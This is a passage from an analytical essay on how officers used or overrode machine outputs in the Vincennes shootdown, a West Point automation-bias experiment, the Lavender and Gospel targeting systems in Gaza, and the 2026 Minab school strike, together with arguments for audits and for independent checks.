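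None of these measurements identified the aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify an aircraft's type. The radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. Operators supplied the labels themselves. One classified the track as "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, and three minutes later another tagged it on the large display as an F-14, a fighter that Iran also flew. An officer looking at that display would have seen a colleague's mistaken identification. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* was closer to the record when it reported that the crew had misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing.

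The F-14 label came from trusting an instrument. The identification officer reported a Mode II signal with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had read it on a separate device that receives replies from a set distance and does not follow a moving aircraft unless the operator adjusts it. He had set it to the area of Bandar Abbas, where it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day was carrying signals unusually far. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, noted that the signal never reappeared and that the ship's main radar system held only the Mode III code.

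The crew therefore gave too much weight to a brief reading from one instrument and too little to the continuous measurements of another. They overruled the machine on the aircraft's altitude, but not in coming to believe it was an F-14.

### How an expectation changed the reading of the data

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and in April its fighters had flown from there during a battle with American ships. Now an aircraft had taken off from the same airfield during a gunfight.

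The tactical information coordinator, who relayed data about aircraft, was certain that this one was an F-14. The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the coordinator began reporting that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. He repeated the warning in every gap on the busy voice circuit, and by the end he was shouting.

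Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy to explain why witnesses' memories differed so much from the tapes. They suggested fatigue, stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects or misperceives conflicting data. In an attack, the aircraft would be expected to descend rather than climb.

The explanation is plausible, but the specialists offered it after the event and said only that it could apply. Some of the errors may have had other causes. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at about the time of firing, but the system held that figure only after the missiles had hit and the wreckage was falling. They may have seen it then and misremembered the time. The airliner's track number had also changed from 4474. When an operator briefly called up 4474 later, he got another aircraft, 110 miles away and flying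 at 448 knots. Some of the crew recalled the airliner's speed as 445 knots, so they may have confused the two tracks. That might also explain the reports of a descent if the other aircraft was descending, but Fogarty's report gives only one altitude for it, 11,900 feet.

Whatever caused the mistake, nobody checked it before it reached Rogers. His principal air-warfare adviser could have seen the altitude increasing on a readout directly in front of him, but he did not look because he knew the men making the reports and had no reason to doubt them. Rogers relied on this adviser and did not usually read a console himself. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently. Their agreement may therefore have added little evidence, as with Schomburg's opinion in the Columbia case.

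Other people read the situation differently. An officer on Vincennes saw the aircraft slowly rising, jumped up and told Rogers that it was a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, operators saw a rising altitude and a Mode III code and judged the aircraft to be the regular airliner. They recalled telling the officer who directed the ship's tactics, but he did not recall hearing it. The captain of Sides concluded that the aircraft was no threat, though his judgement was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

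The crew on Vincennes also misread the aircraft's silence. Between them, the two ships sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. Some of the military-frequency warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". An airliner's pilots would not have thought these were meant for them, even if they had been listening. Fogarty found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft a ship was calling. The crew still treated the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility, much as the Patriot crew did when the Tornado's failed transponder did not reply.

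Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the ship was already in a fight and an aircraft from a military airfield was approaching it without answering. He thought Rogers had no other prudent course. Crowe had repeated the crew's version in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his first statement, that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside the corridor.

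Crist's view seems stronger. Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, against his adviser's recommendation, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He was evidently still open to contrary evidence with two minutes to go. A glance at the readout would have taken a second or two and could have changed his mind, so firing without that check was premature by the test used for the flood manager, even with so little time.

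### Why the two cases need different remedies

The Patriot crew accepted a machine's wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew made their own and interpreted the evidence to fit it. A general warning to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but someone aboard Vincennes needed to believe a number on a screen. International texts on military AI tend to name only automation bias, so they address only the Patriot crew's error.

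The measurements were apparently sound both times. Patriot tracked the Tornado's descent, and Aegis tracked the airliner's climb. The mistake came when a person or program misidentified the object being tracked. Operators might therefore do better to distinguish the measurements in an output from the interpretations than to trust the whole machine equally. The display can help them do so. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens, because these could not show altitude in real time and senior officers had to look back and forth between displays.

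Sometimes following the machine is correct. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. She argues that placing a person in front of a machine does not make the machine safe. Reliable automation also has its own risk. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported more automation bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

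Neither case is a pure example of option filtering. Rogers heard "possible COMAIR", and the Patriot crew's IFF check tested whether the track was friendly. The Patriot case comes closer, because the screen showed a single classification and the crew lacked the communications that might have corrected it. Still, both crews knew enough to hold fire, whereas in the triage trap the alternative is removed before the commander sees it.

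### Testing cadets on right and wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to measure both errors in future officers. They compared the results with those of 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a partly hidden image and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave a first answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice was either right or wrong and came from either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.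 These variations made eight conditions, and a ninth offered no advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting a correct AI answer, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

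The cadets switched to wrong AI answers less than half as often as the public. The rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), in a statistical model that included only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Cadets also responded to how well tested the source was, but hardly at all to whether it was a person or a machine. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust matched the reliability of the advice better than the public's did.

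That conclusion needs some qualification. The public's practice score was close to chance, so they had more reason to take advice, and the statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference. The cadets were volunteers who took part three years later, when AI tools were much more common. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that military training caused the result. The experimenters also varied the description of the source separately from whether its advice was right, so trusting the well-tested source more, though sensible in ordinary life, could not improve anyone's score here.

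The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Five easier rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would give about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. The true rate of aversion would then be much lower than 44 per cent. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

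Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found much heavier reliance on wrong advice. Gupta (2026) reports in an opinion article, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, that people followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong, and were more confident in their answers even after it had misled them. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty answer. If three in four people followed a wrong answer without a limit, tripling the odds from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1 would raise that share to nine in ten. Gupta does not describe the task, so the gap between these figures and West Point's may reflect differences between the experiments as much as differences between the people. Wrong advice was easier to resist in the West Point experiment because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any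 advice and, in the easier rounds, could check the advice against a guide.

The West Point experiment gave cadets both possible answers, one of which was always correct. A military staff planning how to cross a river has to think of the crossings first, usually has no guide to check them against, and may read the software's draft before forming its own view. Each cadet also worked alone, whereas members of a staff influence one another, as the crew of Vincennes did. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments as a next step. They tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. If the software never lists a ford two miles upstream, officers who would do well on the aircraft test could still overlook it, because there is no wrong advice to reject.

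## Lavender in Gaza: choosing from a list the system has made

The West Point cadets could see both of the answers they were choosing between. During the war in Gaza, which followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers reviewed people and buildings that software had selected from a much larger pool. Most of the public evidence about these reviews comes from anonymous soldiers and officers, so it is weaker than the accident reports on Columbia and Vincennes.

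### What Gospel and Lavender do

Unlike Lavender, which nominates people, Gospel nominates places. Dwoskin (2024), in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes Gospel as software that searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to a "target bank". According to Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, analysts could produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, which then generated 100 a day.

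The first detailed account of Lavender was +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers label a few confirmed militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, and the software scores each person by how closely their data resemble those of the confirmed militants. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could reportedly raise a score. Civilians in a war also change phones and addresses, so resembling a militant in the data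 does not prove membership.

### What the officers alleged and the army denied

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected, and judged that it was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers adopt the lists without asking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Expected civilian deaths were assessed afterwards. The 20-second check could not catch a civilian man whom the software had selected by mistake, such as one using a phone that his brother in Hamas had given him.

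The army rejected this account. Its statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that the army used AI to predict whether a person was a terrorist. The army also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. UPI (2024) reported that, within days, a spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information.

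Both sides could be right about independent examination, since the directives may well have required it while some officers skipped it. The denial that prediction was used is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

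| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts use Lavender to collect and analyse information on suspected militants | Documented | The army's own statements |
| Lavender predicts who is a militant | Disputed | Sources of +972 Magazine and Dwoskin; the army denies it |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Disputed | Four of +972 Magazine's sources; the army denies having such a kill list |
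| A sample check found 90 per cent accuracy | Alleged | +972 Magazine's sources |
| Reviews took about 20 seconds | Disputed | One officer; Dwoskin's sources gave longer times |
| The army relaxed its rule on confirming Lavender's predictions | Alleged | Two of Dwoskin's sources |

### How long the reviews took

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They cite only Dwoskin's investigation, which found that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours.

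Dwoskin's evidence supports a narrower correction, which is that twenty seconds was probably not the usual length of a review but is believable for some units in the first weeks of the war. Two of her sources said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier told her some poorly trained troops attacked people with no corroboration. Another source said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male, which matches B.'s account.

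The agreement between the two investigations is also weaker than it looks, because the sources are anonymous and some of the same people may have spoken to both. +972 Magazine's sources disagree about dates. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, while others said that officers received general permission to use the lists after about two weeks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully verify such claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

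In October 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeated the error rate of about 10 per cent. The figure is easy to misread because it describes one sample at one threshold, and B. said that the threshold moved. Suppose a system lists 1,000 people and is right about 900 of them. If someone then lowers the threshold and adds another 1,000, of whom only 600 belong on the list, accuracy falls from 90 to 75 per cent, although the software has not changed.

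The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted such people as correct identifications. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

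### How a list narrows a decision

Even a careful reviewer works within limits that other people have set. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American military AI, write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Talbert calls this pattern the triage trap.

The score threshold determines who appears on the list. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were shouting for more. At times the list then filled with police officers and civil defence staff. A reviewer who was equally careful at either threshold would have approved more mistakes at the lower one, because more of the entries were wrong.

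The ranking determines which entries reviewers see first. If they have time for only 20 of 60, they never examine the other 40, and a small change in how the software weighs the evidence can move someone into or out of the first 20.

The number of candidates that reviewers must clear each day determines how long they can spend on each one. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 80 hours a day between them, which allows four hours per candidate if they must clear 20 and 12 minutes if they must clear 400. In Israel, the pressure for more targets came from the top. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. He was told that the army did not have 5,000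 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. The essay is a polemic, and these totals do not show how many targets software nominated, but the army itself announced on 2 November that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000.

The option of taking no action can also disappear. A reviewer could refuse one name, but a source told +972 Magazine that officers then moved straight to the next, because "the targets never end". Nobody reviewing single names could choose fewer strikes overall. Another source said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This seemed to him a serious decision only in retrospect. Ben Daniel argues that the laws of war examine attacks one at a time, and that examining thousands of approvals separately shows almost nothing about their combined result.

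Former officials told Dwoskin that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. One doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. Without this information, a commander could not tell when to question the list itself.

### The ceiling formula

Suppose a health authority wants to build a hospital. Software scores 400 plots of land and shows the board the ten with the highest scores. If the board can choose only from those ten, then

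P(right option chosen) = P(it is shown) × P(it is chosen if shown).

If the best plot reaches the shortlist 80 per cent of the time, and the board picks it 95 per cent of the time when it is there, the board chooses the best plot in 76 per cent of decisions (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76). Out of 100 such decisions, 24 go wrong, and in 20 of those the best plot was never on the shortlist. Better training for the board could prevent at most four of the errors, while a shortlist that always included the best plot would prevent 19.

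A longer list is not always better. Showing 20 plots might raise the first probability to 0.90, but if the board had half as long for each plot and picked the best one only 80 per cent of the time, the result would fall to 0.72. Letting the board ask for plots outside the list might help more. Suppose this recovered the best plot in a quarter of the cases where the software had dropped it, and the board otherwise did as well as before. It would add 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 and bring the total to 0.81, which is more than the 0.80 a perfect board could achieve with the original list alone.

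The formula needs some adapting for Lavender. The board wants one plot, whereas the officers judged thousands of people separately, and the most serious error the sources allege is that the list included people who did not belong on it. For a civilian listed by mistake, the right option is to leave him alone. To choose it, the reviewer needs to see evidence of the mistake, for instance that the phone has changed hands. If the file contains such evidence in three out of ten mistaken cases, even a perfect reviewer who has only the file can be expected to catch just three in ten.

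### Would a human filter do better?

Any search this large needs a filter, and human filters also discard options without examining them. In earlier wars, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army reserved strikes on private homes for a few dozen senior operatives and did not routinely track junior ones. Analysts had therefore excluded nearly everyone without scoring them. People may also make more mistakes than software. A commentator in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* found 90 per cent accuracy surprisingly high and suspected that American forces had been wrong considerably more often in Iraq and Afghanistan. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. The army told Dwoskin that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

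This argument deserves to be taken seriously, although the comparison with American forces is a guess. Its weakness is that it compares error rates and leaves out volume. Analysts who could prepare only 50 names and were wrong about 20 per cent of them would list ten people by mistake, while a system that was wrong about 10 per cent of 37,000 names would list 3,700. Software can have a lower error rate and still produce far more errors, because it removes the limit that slow human work imposed on the number of names.

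To find out which filter discards better options, someone has to examine what each one rejected. The check that +972 Magazine describes covered only people whom Lavender had selected, so it could not show whom the software had missed or how well a human filter would have done. In the hospital case, experienced planners and the software would each shortlist ten plots from the same 400. Auditors would take a random sample from each set of rejects, mix in the shortlisted plots and remove the scores. Independent surveyors would assess them all without knowing each plot's source. If the planners had discarded more serious rivals than the software, the case for the software would be stronger, at least for that task. Software is easier to audit in this way because it can store a score for every plot it rejects, while planners rarely record the plots they never considered.

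Such an audit needs a fairly large sample. If the surveyors check 60 of the software's 390 rejects and find no serious rival, the true share could still be about 5 per cent, or up to 19 overlooked plots, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Auditors should sample most heavily just below the threshold, where serious rivals are most likely, but also take some plots from the very bottom, in case the software scored them badly only because data were missing.

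In Gaza, auditors would also have to check the people on the list against evidence the software had not used, separately for each threshold. They should count how many entries reviewers refused. If one entry in ten was wrong and reviewers refused only one in a hundred, the reviewers missed at least nine in ten of the mistakes. Only the Israeli army has the records needed for that count.

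## The Minab school strike, 2026: warnings that did not reach the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Minab entry was an old record of a military compound that was probably correct when it was made, whereas in Gaza officers alleged that software had put the wrong people on a list. Nobody updated the Minab record after part of the compound became a school, and it passed through newer software and several stages of human review before reaching the first day's target list.

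### What is known, and from whom

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but has not published its findings. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. On 27 November, ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a dispatch by the Spanish agency EFE, reported that the conclusions were still undisclosed. Testifying to Congress in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), linked the impact to an American attack, but Washington has not formally accepted responsibility.

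Most of what the public knows about the decision therefore comes from anonymous officials. The most detailed account is Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation. CNN had published a narrower allegation in July, citing three people familiar with the decision-making. Aydogan (2026), The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Straight Arrow News all repeated it, but the allegation still relies on the same three people. Some of them may also have spoken to Bloomberg.

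According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, writes that the mission sent Washington three letters and got no reply, so its account of the American decision had no input from the US government.

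### How many people died

Nobody has made a final count. Early reports called the building a girls' school, but ABC Color's figures for the dead pupils are 73 boys and 47 girls.

| Who gave the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, according to Aydogan and Straight Arrow News | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, according to Gulf News | 168 | Most |
| Independent investigators cited by Shalev | 157 | 123 |
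| EFE, in ABC Color | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International, according to Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Reports seem to use the number 168 in two ways. Some give it as the number of children and add 14 teachers, for a total of 182. Others give 168 as the total, as the UN's human rights chief did in March in OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). If 168 was originally the total, 182 counts the teachers twice, and CNN's "nearly 200" may have the same origin.

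The lower counts are more consistent with each other. The UN mission's figure of at least 178 dead covers two strikes. Subtracting the 22 people who died at a sports complex in another town, Lamerd, leaves 156 for the school. Minab's prosecutor also gave a toll of 156, but several of the other sources may have taken the number from him.

### How the record went out of date

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in one compound. By 2016, according to Straight Arrow News, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, and by the time of the strike it had 403 pupils.

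In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets. According to a headline in *The Decoder*, the note identified the site as a school, but the officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times mention only remarks about modifications. The difference matters because a remark about a new wall might have prompted someone to look again, whereas the word "school" should have been enough to stop the strike.

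The fuller version of that report, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Each reviewer who opened the official record would have seen it listed as a military site, with no sign that anyone disagreed. Recording a doubt does little good if the organisation stores it apart from the claim it contradicts. The analyst's doubt about Minab apparently reached nobody who was choosing targets, whereas Rodney Rocha's request for images of Columbia did reach shuttle managers.

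The age of the pictures that staff relied on is harder to establish. The Free Press Journal relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But the fence, separate entrance and playground were already in place in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the imagery was older than reported, it was too coarse to show these details, or staff missed them. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, which would fit a picture taken before the fence went up. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a more careful look might have found the school in a picture from 2019 but could not have found it in one from 2013.

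### What MIDB, MARS and Maven did

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the Pentagon's older store of target records, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. When a fence goes up in Minab, someone has to notice it and enter the change. The changeover to a more automated database, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. According to CNN's sources, the old intelligence came from both databases. Moving to a new database does not make a record more current if the record is copied from the old one or if the same analysts still have to correct it.

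In March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike. According to a passage of that report quoted by FlowingData (2026), Centcom officers created the target coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had provided.

After the databases, staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources into one view and helps staff develop targets, compare them and coordinate operations. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list, and according to the database the site belonged to that division.

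In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included assessing how well each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Ranking the sites faster did not establish what they were, and a site that appeared to serve the operation's aims could still be a school.

The officials allege that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it was not doing. It is unclear why they expected this. No published account claims that Maven classified the school as a military site. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that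 users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

Palantir's answer may be right about each party's responsibilities, but it does not show that the staff knew them. Software that gathers 150 sources into one display could easily give the impression that it has compared them, and a display without a warning looks the same whether the software has checked the record or cannot check it.

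### A note about one site and flags on many

CNN's sources described a second kind of warning, which did reach the people approving targets. The platform staff use to develop targets marked some Iranian records as out of date and in need of checking. Analysts had started updating records before the war but had not finished. Aydogan reports that they began with mobile and higher-threat sites, which left fixed sites like the Minab compound largely unverified. Senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway, for "expediency", according to two of the sources, who said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. CNN's opening sentence, which Libnanews (2026) reproduces, includes the school strike among those approved this way.

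The 2019 note, which concerned this particular site, was lost because it stayed in the wrong tool. The flags failed for a different reason. They were in the right place but showed only that a record was old, which does little to identify the dangerous one when many records are old.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a list has 1,000 targets and the records for 600 of them are flagged as old. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a record with a recent picture, checking all 600 would take 300 hours, or a day and a half for twenty analysts working ten-hour days. A commander in a hurry might refuse that. But if a search of the other intelligence tools found that analysts had noted physical changes at 20 of the 600 sites, one analyst could check those 20 in ten hours. Linking the notes to the flags would have given staff a short list of sites to check first, instead of a general complaint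 about old data.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts do not fully agree. If age warnings were already visible on the target-development platform, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to produce them. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over into Maven, or different people saw different screens. Someone later in the process might then have seen no warning in Maven and assumed that an earlier team had cleared the record. Nobody has confirmed this, and the Pentagon's report could settle it.

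### How one record could pass every check

The military calls the sequence from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". It has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Each of these layers could reasonably have assumed that another was checking whether the building was still military. In the right-hand column below, the expectation about Maven was reported by officials, and the other entries are inferences from what each layer did.

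| Layer | What it added | Where it could assume the check took place |
|---|---|---|
| Database (MIDB, MARS) | A classification as a Guard facility | Later, when staff re-verified the record before a strike |
| Analyst in 2019 | A note about changes to the site | With whoever maintained the database |
| Centcom targeting staff | Coordinates | At the agency that supplied the data |
| Maven | A place among the recommended targets | In the underlying data, for which the government was responsible |
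| Staff reading Maven's output | Agreement that the target was suitable | In Maven |
| Lawyers and commanders | Review and approval | In all the work already done |

By the time the target came up for approval, it had a classification, coordinates and a recommendation. All three depended on the old record, though they would have looked like three findings in favour of approval. As with the three advisers who repeat one another, the later ones added almost nothing to the first. The Free Press Journal reported that investigators found the people involved remained highly confident that the site was a Guard facility. Their confidence would have been reasonable if each step had tested the classification again.

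Adding reviewers can make matters worse if they rely on one another. Suppose four people review an incorrect record in turn, and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the error if they check the record properly against fresh evidence. The chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each instead trusts the other three and only glances at the record, with a 10 per cent chance of noticing the error, the chance that all four miss it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. One person who knew that nobody else would check, and examined the record properly, would miss the error only 50 per cent of the time. Reviewers who look only at the record itself cannot find the error, however carefully they read, because nothing in the record is inconsistent.

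According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission wrote that the United States relied on another possible confirmation, intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not verify it adequately. This is hard to reconcile with the account of a low-priority building that nobody had looked at for years. Both could be true if a recent report placed the commander somewhere in the Guard compound and staff used the old record to decide which buildings belonged to the compound. The new report would then have seemed to support the old record while depending on it. This is a guess, and the officials who described the Pentagon's investigation have not publicly confirmed that this intelligence existed.

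### Which cause mattered most

The officials blamed a combination of old intelligence, haste, cuts to the staff who protect civilians and too much reliance on AI. These explanations are compatible, but some have stronger evidence than others.

The stale record is the best-supported explanation. It appears in every detailed account, including a March Washington Post report, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in which officials already pointed to an intelligence error on the target list. Without that error, the school would presumably not have been a target. But old data are too common to be the whole explanation. The Decoder reports that in Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A military that often works with old records needs a way to catch errors in them before it fires.

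Haste helps explain why nobody caught the error in the final stage of targeting. In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Yet the school had been separate from the base for about ten years, and people had reviewed the building in peacetime without correcting the entry. With an extra week, the analysts might have got to the fixed sites, but they might equally have reviewed the same record again without correcting it.

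Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that Centcom later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. A review by this team would have been the most valuable kind of check here. The team's job included mapping the civilians around a target, so it would have started from a different question and probably from different evidence. It also developed lower-risk ways of carrying out a strike, so leaving it out removed a possible source of alternatives as well as a reviewer. Officials say it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school,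 and one person covering all of Centcom's area could hardly have examined 1,000 targets.

The case against AI is the weakest of the four. Some staff evidently showed a form of automation bias by trusting Maven to do something it did not do. But the wrong entry predated Maven's role in the campaign. The site may have been on target lists for years, since the databases had long classified it as a Guard facility and people had repeatedly reviewed it. If so, Maven helped move an existing target up to the first day but did not find it, and an older, slower process might have selected it too. The stronger argument against the software concerns volume, as it did with Gospel and Lavender. If preparing each list had still taken hours, planners might have had to choose fewer targets for the first day, and a fixed site with an old record might have dropped off the list.

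The reported decision to approve targets despite the age flags seems the most important step, because it is the only point where, on the published evidence, somebody had both a warning and the authority to act on it. That judgement depends on CNN's three sources, and the Pentagon's report could overturn it.

### Was there time to check?

Unlike the Patriot crew, who had one minute, Centcom was planning an attack whose date its own government could choose. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that hurrying to hit planned targets in an operation launched by choice is different from hurrying in response to an attack. The planners did have a serious reason to strike so much at once, which was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could retaliate, but that reason does not apply equally to every building. A fixed site will still be there the next day, although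 people and equipment may have left it. Being a fixed site put Minab low on the list for fresh intelligence, but it should also have made the strike there easier to postpone.

The plausible alternative was that the building was no longer military, which commercial satellite pictures and an American analyst's note supported. Planners could have acted on it by removing one point of impact and keeping the rest of the attack on the base. Checking a recent picture would have taken half an hour, and it was worth doing even if the chance of finding a mistake was small, because a mistake could kill a classroom full of children. By the test used for the flood manager, approving this target without that check was premature. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) takes a similar view in legal terms, treating the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

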